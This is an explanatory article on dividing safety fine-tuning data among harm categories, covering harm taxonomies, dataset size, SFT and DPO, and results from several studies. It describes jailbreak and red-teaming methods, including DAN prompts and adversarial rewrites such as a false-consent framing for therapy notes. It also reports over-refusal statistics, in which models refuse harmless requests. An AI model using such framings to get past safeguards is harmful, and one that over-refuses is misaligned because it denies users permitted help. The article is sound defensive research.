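# Dividing safety fine-tuning data among categories of harm

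## What a safety training set contains and what has to be decided

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. The model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no reliable habit of refusing. Fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of chosen examples to shape how it answers. Each safety example pairs a harmful or sensitive request with the reply the model should give. Developers usually mix these examples with ordinary instructions, as Meta's engineers did when they included adversarial prompts and safe demonstrations in the general fine-tuning of *Llama 2* (2023). *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives two reasons for combining the two kinds of data. Training on ordinary tasks can weaken refusals that a model already has, and too much safety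 training can make it refuse harmless requests or lose ability.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) includes a mild safety example in which the request is for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The reply apologises, declines because burglary is illegal, and offers help with something legal instead. Examples for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also include that working. In one example from *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a user who wants to harass certain witnesses asks where they live. The reply starts with a paragraph of reasoning that refers to the policy on harassment and concludes that the intent is clear, followed by a short refusal.

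### Single replies and pairs of replies

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce the reply in the example. Write x for the request and y_1, y_2 and so on for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply. Training adjusts the model so as to lower the sum

−log π(y_1 | x) − log π(y_2 | x, y_1) − …

where π is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. Wang and colleagues count only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer in this sum, so the model gets practice in answering harmful requests and none in writing them.

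SFT gives the model a reply to imitate but nothing to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a method, DPO, that supplies the contrast. Each example now holds a request x, a preferred reply y_w and a dispreferred reply y_l, and a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, serves as the point of comparison. The loss for one example is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

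where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The square bracket measures how much further the model now leans towards the preferred reply than the copy did. Each update pushes the preferred reply up and the dispreferred one down, with most weight on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

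One DPO example is a request with two replies, and what a model learns from it depends on how the replies differ. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked several replies to each request by harmlessness. They had to rank every safe reply above every unsafe one, but among safe replies the guidelines favoured one with advice or legal context over a bare refusal. A pair from such a ranking may therefore train a model to refuse or, if both replies are safe, only to refuse better.

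### Lists of harms

A developer needs a list of harm categories to say which harms a training set covers, and published lists range from eight categories to 314. Wang and colleagues use eight broad categories, such as self-harm, privacy and illicit behaviour, and Ji and colleagues use 14. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merges the lists behind ten earlier test sets into 44 categories, which four of its authors revised until none of them wanted further changes. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws 314 categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and groups them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

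The choice matters even for a single request. Take one for a deceptive email that tricks people into handing over their bank details.

| List | Classes | Where the phishing email falls |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (Wang and colleagues) | 8 | Privacy and personal data, although the definition of illicit behaviour mentions fraud |
| BeaverTails (Ji and colleagues) | 14 | Most naturally financial crime, whose definition mentions fraud; privacy violation could apply too |
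| SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues) | 44 | Fraud, scams and deception, with a phishing email as the stock example |
| AIR-Bench (Zeng and colleagues) | 314 | "Spear phishing" under security risks, or "Phishing/Catfishing" under fraud |

Suppose a developer has a hundred such requests and nothing else on fraud or privacy. Which harms the set covers depends on the list used to classify it. Under the eight-class list, it covers privacy, though it contains no request to expose anyone's home address. Under the 44-class list, it covers fraud but has no examples in the separate class for personal information. Under the 314-class list, it covers one or two narrow classes but has no examples of spam, other scams, fake medicines or impersonation, which are listed with phishing under fraud.

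An even division across a list isn't neutral either, because every list divides some kinds of harm more finely than others. Zeng and colleagues obtain 60 of their 314 classes by crossing three kinds of discrimination with 20 personal characteristics, and another 72 by crossing eight kinds of privacy violation with nine kinds of data, but they give self-harm only three. A developer who spread 1,000 examples evenly over the 314 classes would put about 420 into discrimination and privacy and about ten into self-harm. An even division would give self-harm 23 examples under the 44-class list, 71 under the 14-class list and 125 under the eight-class one. Some classes may not belong in the safety data at all. For example, Xie and colleagues include medical and legal advice, which many developers want their models to give.

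### The decision in symbols

Let K be the number of categories in the chosen list and N the total number of safety examples. The developer has to pick whole numbers n_1, n_2, …, n_K, none of them negative, such that

n_1 + n_2 + … + n_K = N.

Volume is N, breadth is the number of categories for which n_k is above zero, and evenness is how nearly equal the counts are among those categories. A developer can change one of the three without changing the others. For example, doubling every count changes only the volume, and moving some examples from a large category to a small one changes only the evenness.

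It helps to have one figure that combines breadth with evenness. Write p_k = n_k / N for the share of category k. The effective number of categories is then

1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K²).

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two examples, drawn at random with replacement, fall in the same category. If ten categories hold equal shares, that chance is one in ten and the effective number of categories is ten. Ecologists use the same measure for species diversity and call it the inverse Simpson index.

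Suppose a set of 1,000 examples has 550 in one category and 50 in each of nine others. The large category contributes 0.55² = 0.3025 to the sum of squared shares. Each small one contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.0225 for all nine. The total is 0.325, and 1 / 0.325 is about 3.1. So this set has a breadth of ten but is about as concentrated as one that divides its examples equally among three categories. Such imbalance is common in the datasets that developers use.

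The effective number of categories does not depend on the size of the training set. A set of 20 examples, with 11 in one category and one in each of nine others, also has 3.1 effective categories. But the number changes with the list of categories. If a finer list split the large category in the 1,000-example set into 11 classes of 50 examples each, the set would have 20 equal classes, and the effective number would rise from 3.1 to 20 without any new examples. Comparisons between training sets therefore make sense only under a common list. The calculation also requires the shares to add up to one, which they do not when an example carries several labels, as examples in BeaverTails often do. The developer must then choose a main label for each example or split it among its categories.

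### How researchers measure the result

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe reply, so lower is better. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compute it on adversarial requests from SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful prompts, with a second model judging each reply safe or unsafe. The result depends heavily on the requests and the judge, so rates can be compared within one test but hardly at all between tests. In a comparison by Xie and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave unsafe replies to 13.9 per cent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, 3.5 per cent in SALAD-Bench and 0.8 per cent in HarmBench.

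The harm score grades how harmful a reply is on a scale from 0 to 4. The scale comes from hired workers who tried to draw harmful output from a model and then rated each conversation, with 0 for no harm and 4 for a strong presence of toxic content. Bianchi and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these ratings, and Pham and colleagues use it to score replies to 700 harmful prompts across the 14 BeaverTails categories. Studies usually report the mean, but a mean of 1 can come from replies that are all slightly harmful or from a quarter scoring 4 and the rest 0. The predictor is also unreliable on harmless instructions, where it often rates helpful answers as harmful because it was trained only on attempts to elicit harm.

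A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both of these measures. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs its own test, usually XSTest. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for it that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. They sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, meaning an objection followed by an answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 per cent.

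Later studies count refusals differently. Pham and colleagues have a classifier mark each reply as a refusal or not, while Wang and colleagues count a partial refusal as half a refusal. Llama 2's over-refusal rate on the same replies could be 38, 49 or 60 per cent, depending on how partial refusals are counted. XSTest groups its prompts mainly by how they resemble unsafe ones (double meanings, figures of speech, video games and so on), so a developer cannot tell from the score which harm category has made the model overcautious.

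### What varies along with category

Suppose a developer adds 200 self-harm examples and the attack success rate on self-harm requests falls. The drop could come from better coverage of the category or from any other differences between the new examples and the old ones. Experiments have shown that several such differences matter on their own.

One decision is how to word the prompts. Bianchi and colleagues took questions, such as how to break into a house, and had a model rewrite them as instructions, such as a request for a step-by-step guide to doing so. They then trained models on the questions, the instructions or an equal mixture of both. The models trained on questions obeyed unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions, although both sets covered the same harms.

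Attack style can mislead in the same way. A set may contain many fraud requests, but if all of them are plainly worded, the model may still comply with disguised versions. Xie and colleagues separated topic from attack style by writing ten plain instructions for each of their 44 categories, then reworking all 440 in 20 ways, including slang, misspelling, appeals to logic, ciphers and translation. Every version covers the same topics in the same proportions, so differences between versions cannot come from the category mix. The rate at which models complied varied considerably between versions.

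In a safety example, the reply matters as much as the request. Pham and colleagues sorted the examples of Bianchi and colleagues into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. While sorting, they also found a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies, with a reply that treats the user as a would-be robber. A tally by category would count this as one more example on crime, although it teaches the model to over-refuse.

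Reply quality is even harder to separate from category. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score about 41,000 replies for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning, and kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. They then removed examples from the largest categories to reach 1,000, but the final set was uneven because some categories had too few replies that passed. A strict standard for replies can therefore partly determine the division among categories before the developer chooses any n_k.

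## Setting the total: how few examples are enough

The total comes first because it limits every later choice. A developer with 500 safety examples and the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench has about 11 for each category, while one with 50,000 can give hundreds even to the smallest. Researchers have used anywhere from one example to tens of thousands to get models to refuse harmful requests. The range is so wide partly because the experiments started from different models and tested them on different requests.

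### The few-hundred result

Bianchi and colleagues first claimed that a few hundred examples are enough, and earlier work gave them some reason to expect this. LIMA, a project they cite, had turned a large language model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The developers of Llama 2 had found that safety data does little harm to a model's helpfulness, as long as the model also gets enough ordinary training data.

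Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions at random from red-team data released by Anthropic. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions and to write safe replies. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or all 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. All three were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow or refuse instructions.

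Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions, which the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The results were similar for the other two models. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2 per cent with no safety examples and 77.1 per cent with 2,000.

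"Enough" overstates this result, though. With 500 examples, LLaMA 7B still had a mean harm score of 1.22 out of 4 on malicious instructions. With 2,000, it showed over-refusal on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues did not test more than 2,000 examples or determine whether larger models need more or fewer.

The experiment tested only plain requests, so the curve doesn't measure how models respond to disguised ones. The training examples also had no category labels, so the results don't show which harms the first few hundred examples covered, or whether some kinds of request kept getting harmful replies.

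The random draw adds a complication, because a larger sample is usually a broader one too. If a kind of harm makes up a share q of the pool, a random sample of N examples misses it entirely with a probability of about

(1 − q)^N.

If a harm accounts for one request in a thousand, the probability that a random sample contains no example of it is 0.90 with 100 examples, 0.61 with 500 and 0.14 with 2,000. Part of the improvement between 100 and 1,000 examples may therefore have come from new kinds of harm rather than more examples of the old ones, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

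A later, finer sweep found that the benefit of adding examples levels off at about the same point. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions with Alpaca, then trained it on 600 to 1,800 safety examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a synthetic set of about 19,000. Of 2,000 harmful test requests, the model answered 55 unsafely after 600 examples, 20 after 1,000 and 14 after 1,800. But the test requests also came from TRIDENT-Edge, so the sweep measures how soon a model learns to refuse requests like those it trained on, which is easier than refusing whatever users may send.

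### Disguised requests

Adversarial requests change how many examples are enough. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched logs of real chatbot conversations for the tricks people use to get past refusals. They found about 105,000 instances and grouped them into roughly 5,700 distinct tactics. They then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics each. In one rewrite, a request for a woman's confidential therapy notes is presented as part of a research project on memory recovery to which she has given full consent.

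The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 requests with replies. About half the requests are harmful, some plain and some adversarial. The rest are harmless but resemble the plain or adversarial ones, such as a question about removing bacteria from raw sushi. To measure the effect of volume, Jiang and colleagues added between 2,000 and 60,000 of these examples to 150,000 ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the refusals. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on all four types together, on plain requests only, and on adversarial requests only, always including harmless lookalikes.

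The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 159 plain HarmBench requests and 300 adversarial requests. These combine HarmBench requests with "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, a family of jailbreaks that users wrote and shared.

| Examples added | Plain requests: mixed training | Plain-only training | Adversarial-only training | DAN requests: mixed training | Plain-only training | Adversarial-only training |
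|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 32.1 | 33.7 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 27.0 | 24.7 | 53.0 | 26.3 |
| 20,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 56.0 | 25.0 |
| 40,000 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 18.9 | 12.3 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| 60,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 46.3 | 10.7 |

On plain requests, the figures agree well with the earlier result. The mixed set of 2,000 examples held only about 500 plain harmful requests and 500 adversarial ones, yet it cut successful attacks from 110 out of 159 to 11. Another 58,000 examples prevented only seven more. The figures are also evidence against treating the few-hundred result as a percentage of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues describe the sufficient amount as about 3 per cent, but here the 2,000 examples made up 1.3 per cent of the mixture, and half of them were harmless.

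With 2,000 mixed examples, a third of the DAN attacks still succeeded. The success rate fell to 12 per cent at about 40,000 examples, and the slight rise at 60,000 is small enough to be noise in a test of 300 requests.

More examples of one type also did not make up for a lack of the other. A model trained on 60,000 plain examples was more vulnerable to DAN requests than one trained on 2,000 mixed examples (46.3 per cent against 33.7). A model trained on 60,000 adversarial examples complied with plain requests more than twice as often as the one trained on the mixed set. Developers would therefore do well to check whether their existing data contains both types before collecting more.

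In the same experiments, models trained on 2,000 mixed examples had an attack success rate of 9.5 per cent on adversarial requests that Jiang and colleagues built with their own method, but 33.7 per cent on DAN. A developer who tests only on requests from the same source as the training data will therefore stop adding examples too early. A larger total also did not help with copyright, even though it is one of the harms that WildJailbreak covers. On HarmBench requests for copyrighted text, the attack success rate was 21.3 per cent with no safety examples and 30 per cent with 60,000.

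The benefit of using a large dataset in full instead of a small sample also depends on the dataset and the model. Li and colleagues compared random samples of 2,400 examples with the full sets they came from, and averaged the attack success rate over six sets of plain and adversarial requests.

| Source of examples | Llama 3.1 8B: 2,400 examples | Llama 3.1 8B: full set | Qwen3.5-9B: 2,400 examples | Qwen3.5-9B: full set |
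|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 17.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

The last 260,000 WildJailbreak examples brought almost no improvement in the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, but in Llama they removed about two-fifths of the remaining failures. A small sample of TRIDENT did better than all of WildJailbreak in both models, though partly because it made them refuse indiscriminately. The Llama model trained on 2,400 TRIDENT-Edge examples refused an average of 52 per cent of the harmless prompts in five over-refusal tests, compared with 29 per cent for the one trained on all of WildJailbreak.

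The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Li and colleagues picked 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as financial fraud. They identified features that are active more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, then repeatedly chose the request that added the most new features per word. Compared with 1,200 randomly chosen examples, this selection cut the attack success rate from 19.7 to 10 per cent on the adversarial part of SALAD-Bench, and from 3.5 to 2.2 per cent on the plain part.

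Li and colleagues attribute the gain to broader coverage, but one of their comparisons makes this doubtful. They also trained a model on 1,200 examples chosen to cover as few of the features as possible. If coverage were the cause, that model should have done clearly worse than the one trained on the random sample, but it did better on three of the six tests and worse on the other three. Some of the gain may come from another property of the chosen requests, perhaps their brevity, since dividing by the number of words favours short ones.

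### Room for harmless examples

A total that counts only harmful requests is incomplete, because the usual remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful replies.

Li and colleagues tested this trade-off directly by keeping the set at 2,400 examples and varying the mix of harmful and harmless requests. When all 2,400 were harmful, the Llama model had an average attack success rate of 2.1 per cent and refused 56 per cent of harmless test prompts. Making half the examples harmless halved those refusals to 28 per cent but roughly doubled the attack success rate to 4.4 per cent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. The developer of a children's tutor, for example, might reasonably accept more refusals to keep the attack success rate lower.

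Harmless examples can also help a model refuse harmful requests. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on WildJailbreak's harmful requests without the harmless ones, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, up from 1.6 per cent, but the attack success rate on DAN requests also rose, from 14 to 36.7 per cent. This may be because a model trained only on harmful examples learns to refuse anything written in the style of its training jailbreaks, which is little help when a jailbreak is written in another style. If the training data also includes harmless requests in the same style, the model has to learn to distinguish requests by what the user is asking for.

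The results on XSTest are harder to reconcile. Bianchi and colleagues saw over-refusal on more than half of their prompts after training with 2,000 harmful examples. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of plain harmful requests, with no harmless lookalikes, and it refused only 10.4 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Neither the number of harmful examples nor the lack of harmless lookalikes can explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues also used about 300,000 ordinary instructions, compared with 20,000 in the Bianchi study, and the two studies used different replies, training methods and ways of counting refusals. So over-refusal doesn't always set in above 2,000 harmful examples, although Li and colleagues cite that number as a general ceiling.

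### A thousand examples out of half a million

Wang and colleagues instead built STAR-1 by gathering as many harmful requests as they could find and discarding nearly all of them. They started with 529,816 requests from 18 public sources. They removed requests that shared long runs of words, then those with similar vocabulary, and finally those with similar meaning as measured by a small language model. They also removed any that were too similar to the test questions. This left 40,961, less than 8 per cent. The headline size of a public dataset, or of several combined, can therefore be a poor guide to how many different requests it contains.

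DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote the reasoning and the reply for each request, and the scoring by GPT-4o reduced the set to the 2,368 examples with full marks. To get from there to 1,000, Wang and colleagues used a rule that takes account of where an example comes from as well as what it is about. Let p_s(x) be the share of the current examples that come from the same source as example x, and p_c(x) the share in the same harm category. The discard score of x is

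P_discard(x) = p_s(x) · p_c(x)

if both shares are at least as large as the average share for a source and for a category, and zero otherwise. The procedure removes the example with the highest score and repeats until 1,000 remain.

Suppose 40 per cent of the examples come from one source and 30 per cent concern illicit behaviour. An example in both groups scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and is among the first removed. An example on illicit behaviour from a source that supplies only 2 per cent of the set scores zero, because that share is below the average, which is about 5.6 per cent for 18 sources. Wang and colleagues call the score a probability, but the procedure involves no chance. It removes examples where a large source and a large category overlap, and leaves the rest alone until those overlaps have shrunk. This makes the set more even, but it doesn't add examples to small categories.

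Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the final 1,000 examples. DeepSeek had made these models by training existing ones on the output of R1. The average attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests fell from 64.2 to 9.7 per cent for the smallest model and from 31.6 to 3.9 per cent for the largest.

They then compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, on the two smaller Qwen models. They also tested a weaker version of their own data, 1,000 examples that scored an average of 7.7 out of 10 instead of full marks. The table gives attack success rates, calculated from the share of safe replies that Wang and colleagues report. The last two columns give average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. All figures are percentages.

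| Training data | Attack success, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.2 | 54.6 | 44.2 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 33.9 | 32.9 | 41.3 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with middling scores | 24.0 | 16.1 | 41.6 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with full marks | 9.7 | 6.7 | 43.0 | 57.4 |

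Using forty times as many SafeChain examples lowered the attack success rate by 5.2 points in the smaller model and 3.5 in the larger. Replacing middling replies with the same number of the best ones lowered it by 14.3 and 9.4 points. For a developer who already has 1,000 examples, this is good evidence that checking the replies helps more than collecting more examples of the same quality.

STAR-1 is weaker evidence about categories. Wang and colleagues name diversity as one of its three principles, but they test only the other two, the quality of the replies and the reasoning. The main text and appendices include no model trained on full-mark examples from fewer categories, on 1,000 full-mark examples drawn at random without the discard rule, or on all 2,368 full-mark examples. The balancing step may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. Wang and colleagues also set the total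 of 1,000 in advance, not because they saw improvement stop there.

STAR-1 also caused over-refusal, which Wang and colleagues tried to reduce with harmless variants of its requests. GPT-4o rewrote each request to remove the harm but keep the wording, for example by turning a question about breaking into a house into one about breaking into a locked spreadsheet. After checks on the replies, 915 of the 1,000 variants remained. Adding them lowered the average over-refusal rate of two models on XSTest from 31.1 to 21.9 per cent, but raised the attack success rate from 6 to 9.7 per cent. STAR-1 therefore needs closer to 2,000 examples than to 1,000 if models are to remain useful on sensitive subjects, and even then the models still refuse about a fifth of the harmless prompts.

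### What raises the number

The smallest totals in the literature come from models that had already learned to refuse. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a single safety example restored the refusals of safety-trained chat models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had damaged them. Attack success rates after the repair varied by only one or two points depending on which model had written the example. The method in *SafeSteer* (2026) needs 100 examples, but it amplifies refusal behaviour that the model already has, so it does not suit a base model.

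In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ten examples were enough. They worked with s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with an average attack success rate of 61.7 per cent over three sets of requests. The chat model it descends from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a rate of only 17.2 per cent, so the reasoning training had probably masked an existing tendency to refuse. They took ten examples from each of three safety sets and compared the results with those from the full sets of about 1,000 examples each. Of these sets, DirectRefusal pairs requests with a short fixed refusal, and R1-ACT has the model assess whether a request is harmful before it answers.

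| Safety set | Attack success, 10 examples | Attack success, full set | Over-refusal on XSTest, 10 examples | Over-refusal on XSTest, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 10.7 | 0.5 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 11.6 | 1.6 | 56.2 | 18.8 |

Ten STAR-1 examples stopped almost as many attacks as 1,000, but the model then refused about 70 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts. When a model refuses that often, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The full R1-ACT set did much better on harmless prompts. It includes harmless requests, whereas the ten examples drawn from it were all harmful. Teaching a model when to refuse takes many more examples than the handful that can make it refuse.

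A model with no earlier safety training needs more examples still, even for the first of these tasks. Bianchi and colleagues' figure of 500 to 1,000 examples and the bend at about 1,000 in Li and colleagues' sweep both come from base models. Li and colleagues trained the base version and the safety-trained chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 2,400 examples, but they reported only general ability for the chat version, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a developer who starts from a base model shouldn't count on ten or a hundred examples being enough.

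Defending against adversarial requests takes more examples whatever the starting point, although choosing them carefully can limit the increase. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), between a quarter and a half of the available jailbreaks worked about as well as all of them in most settings. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts.) These jailbreaks had all succeeded against the model, so none covered attacks it could already resist. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to small language models. Its system keeps generating new red-team requests aimed at the model in training, and it improved safety with as little as one-eleventh of the data used by methods that rely on human labels. A fixed public dataset can't be targeted at a model's current weaknesses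 in this way, so a larger share of its examples will usually be redundant.

Reasoning models seem to need a different kind of example more than a larger number of examples. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1 and kept the final replies, the attack success rate rose from 9.7 to 45.9 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 6.7 to 20.8 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 8.6 per cent after training with it and 2.3 per cent after training without it. A total that was enough for a chat model may therefore be far too small for a reasoning model if the developer reuses the same replies.

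Too many safety examples can also make reasoning models less accurate. Xie, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 examples from DirectRefusal, and its accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent as the set grew. The loss depends heavily on the details of training. The full STAR-1 set took 17 points off the average reasoning score of s1.1-7B, but only three off the 7-billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues, who used a different starting model and a learning rate one-fifth as high. The loss also depends on the wording of the replies. Xie, Huang and colleagues had s1.1-7B rephrase the DirectRefusal examples in its own words before training it on them. With the full set, this raised its average reasoning score from 18.5 to 48.7 per cent, but also raised the attack success rate from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent.

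## Finding out which harms the available data covers

After deciding how many safety examples to use, a developer still has to find out which harms the available examples cover. Many public collections of harmful requests come from red teaming, in which people or models try to get a model to produce harmful output. Red teamers look for weak points and have no particular reason to spread their attempts evenly across harms, so some harms have thousands of requests and others have very few.

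### Where the imbalance starts

The Anthropic set from which Bianchi and colleagues drew their 2,000 questions shows how this happens. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. The researchers suggested a few topics but let the workers choose their own. To spare them distress, the researchers encouraged them to keep to subjects within their own tolerance for risk, which may well have kept people away from subjects such as child abuse and suicide.

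About 50 people made about 80 per cent of the attempts, so the mix of topics largely reflects what they thought of. None of the 113 workers who gave their age in a survey was under 25. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asks for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. Ten groups and 26 letters give 260 requests with little thought.

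Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attempts by topic, with up to two tags each from a list of 20. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating), and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included self-harm, child abuse, terrorism, human trafficking and animal abuse. Reviewers also often used "Other", so the 20 topics left a good deal unclassified.

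However, the tags are only a rough guide to the whole set, because half of the tagged sample came from attempts on a large model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be harmless. That model accounted for only 8 per cent of all attempts.

Some harms were also easier to elicit than others. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language, and according to an Anthropic memo on the same study, workers rated attacks involving misinformation as more successful than those involving digital piracy. If a later dataset keeps only the attacks that worked, a harm that the attacked model already handled well will look rare in it, however often people asked for it.

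Ganguli and colleagues found no request for a malicious program among the workers' attempts, even though the models had trained partly on Python code. The workers also never asked a model to play a malevolent character, although the researchers' own staff had informally discovered that this would make a model produce offensive material.

### What later datasets inherit

BeaverTails takes its requests from the opening questions of these conversations and from one other source. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered each request several times. Crowdworkers then marked every request-reply pair as safe or assigned it to one or more of 14 harm categories. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of labels in the training portion of the larger release, and the shares below are calculated from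 those numbers.

| Harm category | Labels | Share of labels, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | 28.4 |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 59,992 | 21.4 |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 28,769 | 10.3 |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 27,127 | 9.7 |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 24,006 | 8.6 |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 16,724 | 6.0 |
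| Privacy violation | 14,774 | 5.3 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | 3.3 |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 6,876 | 2.5 |
| Misinformation on ethics, laws and safety | 3,835 | 1.4 |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 1.2 |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,457 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 2,024 | 0.7 |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 0.6 |

The two largest of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories hold half of its 280,505 labels, and violence has 39 times as many labels as self-harm. The categories' squared shares add up to 0.162, so the effective number of categories, which is the inverse of that sum, is only about 6.2.

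However, these labels describe unsafe pairs, not requests. If Alpaca gave a harmless answer to a question about suicide, the annotators marked the pair as safe, and it counts towards no category. A developer would want the 134,185 safe pairs in the training portion for supervised fine-tuning, but the table doesn't show which harms they concern. To find out, the developer has to label the requests.

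The categories also overlap. An unsafe pair has about 1.7 labels on average, so violence makes up 28 per cent of the labels but appears on about 48 per cent of the unsafe pairs. Ji and colleagues found that the violence label often appears together with the one for non-violent unethical behaviour, which they explain by noting that the violence category also covers incitement and detailed help with crimes that need no physical force. The large share of violence labels is therefore weak evidence that BeaverTails has many requests about physical attacks.

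Later projects have also reused these requests. The training prompts in *Safe RLHF* (2023) come mostly from the Anthropic set and BeaverTails. Much of BeaverTails itself comes from the Anthropic set, so combining the two adds less variety than one would expect from their sizes.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) controlled the mix more closely in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Their dataset has 44,600 requests and 265,000 request-reply pairs, with labels for 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the requests, working on one category at a time from guidelines and sample prompts. This method lets the developer decide how many requests to generate for each category, so the count no longer depends on what crowdworkers like to write about. But a harm missing from the list gets no quota of its own. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF has no category named for self-harm,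 which would presumably fall under physical or psychological harm.

### Test sets that become training sets

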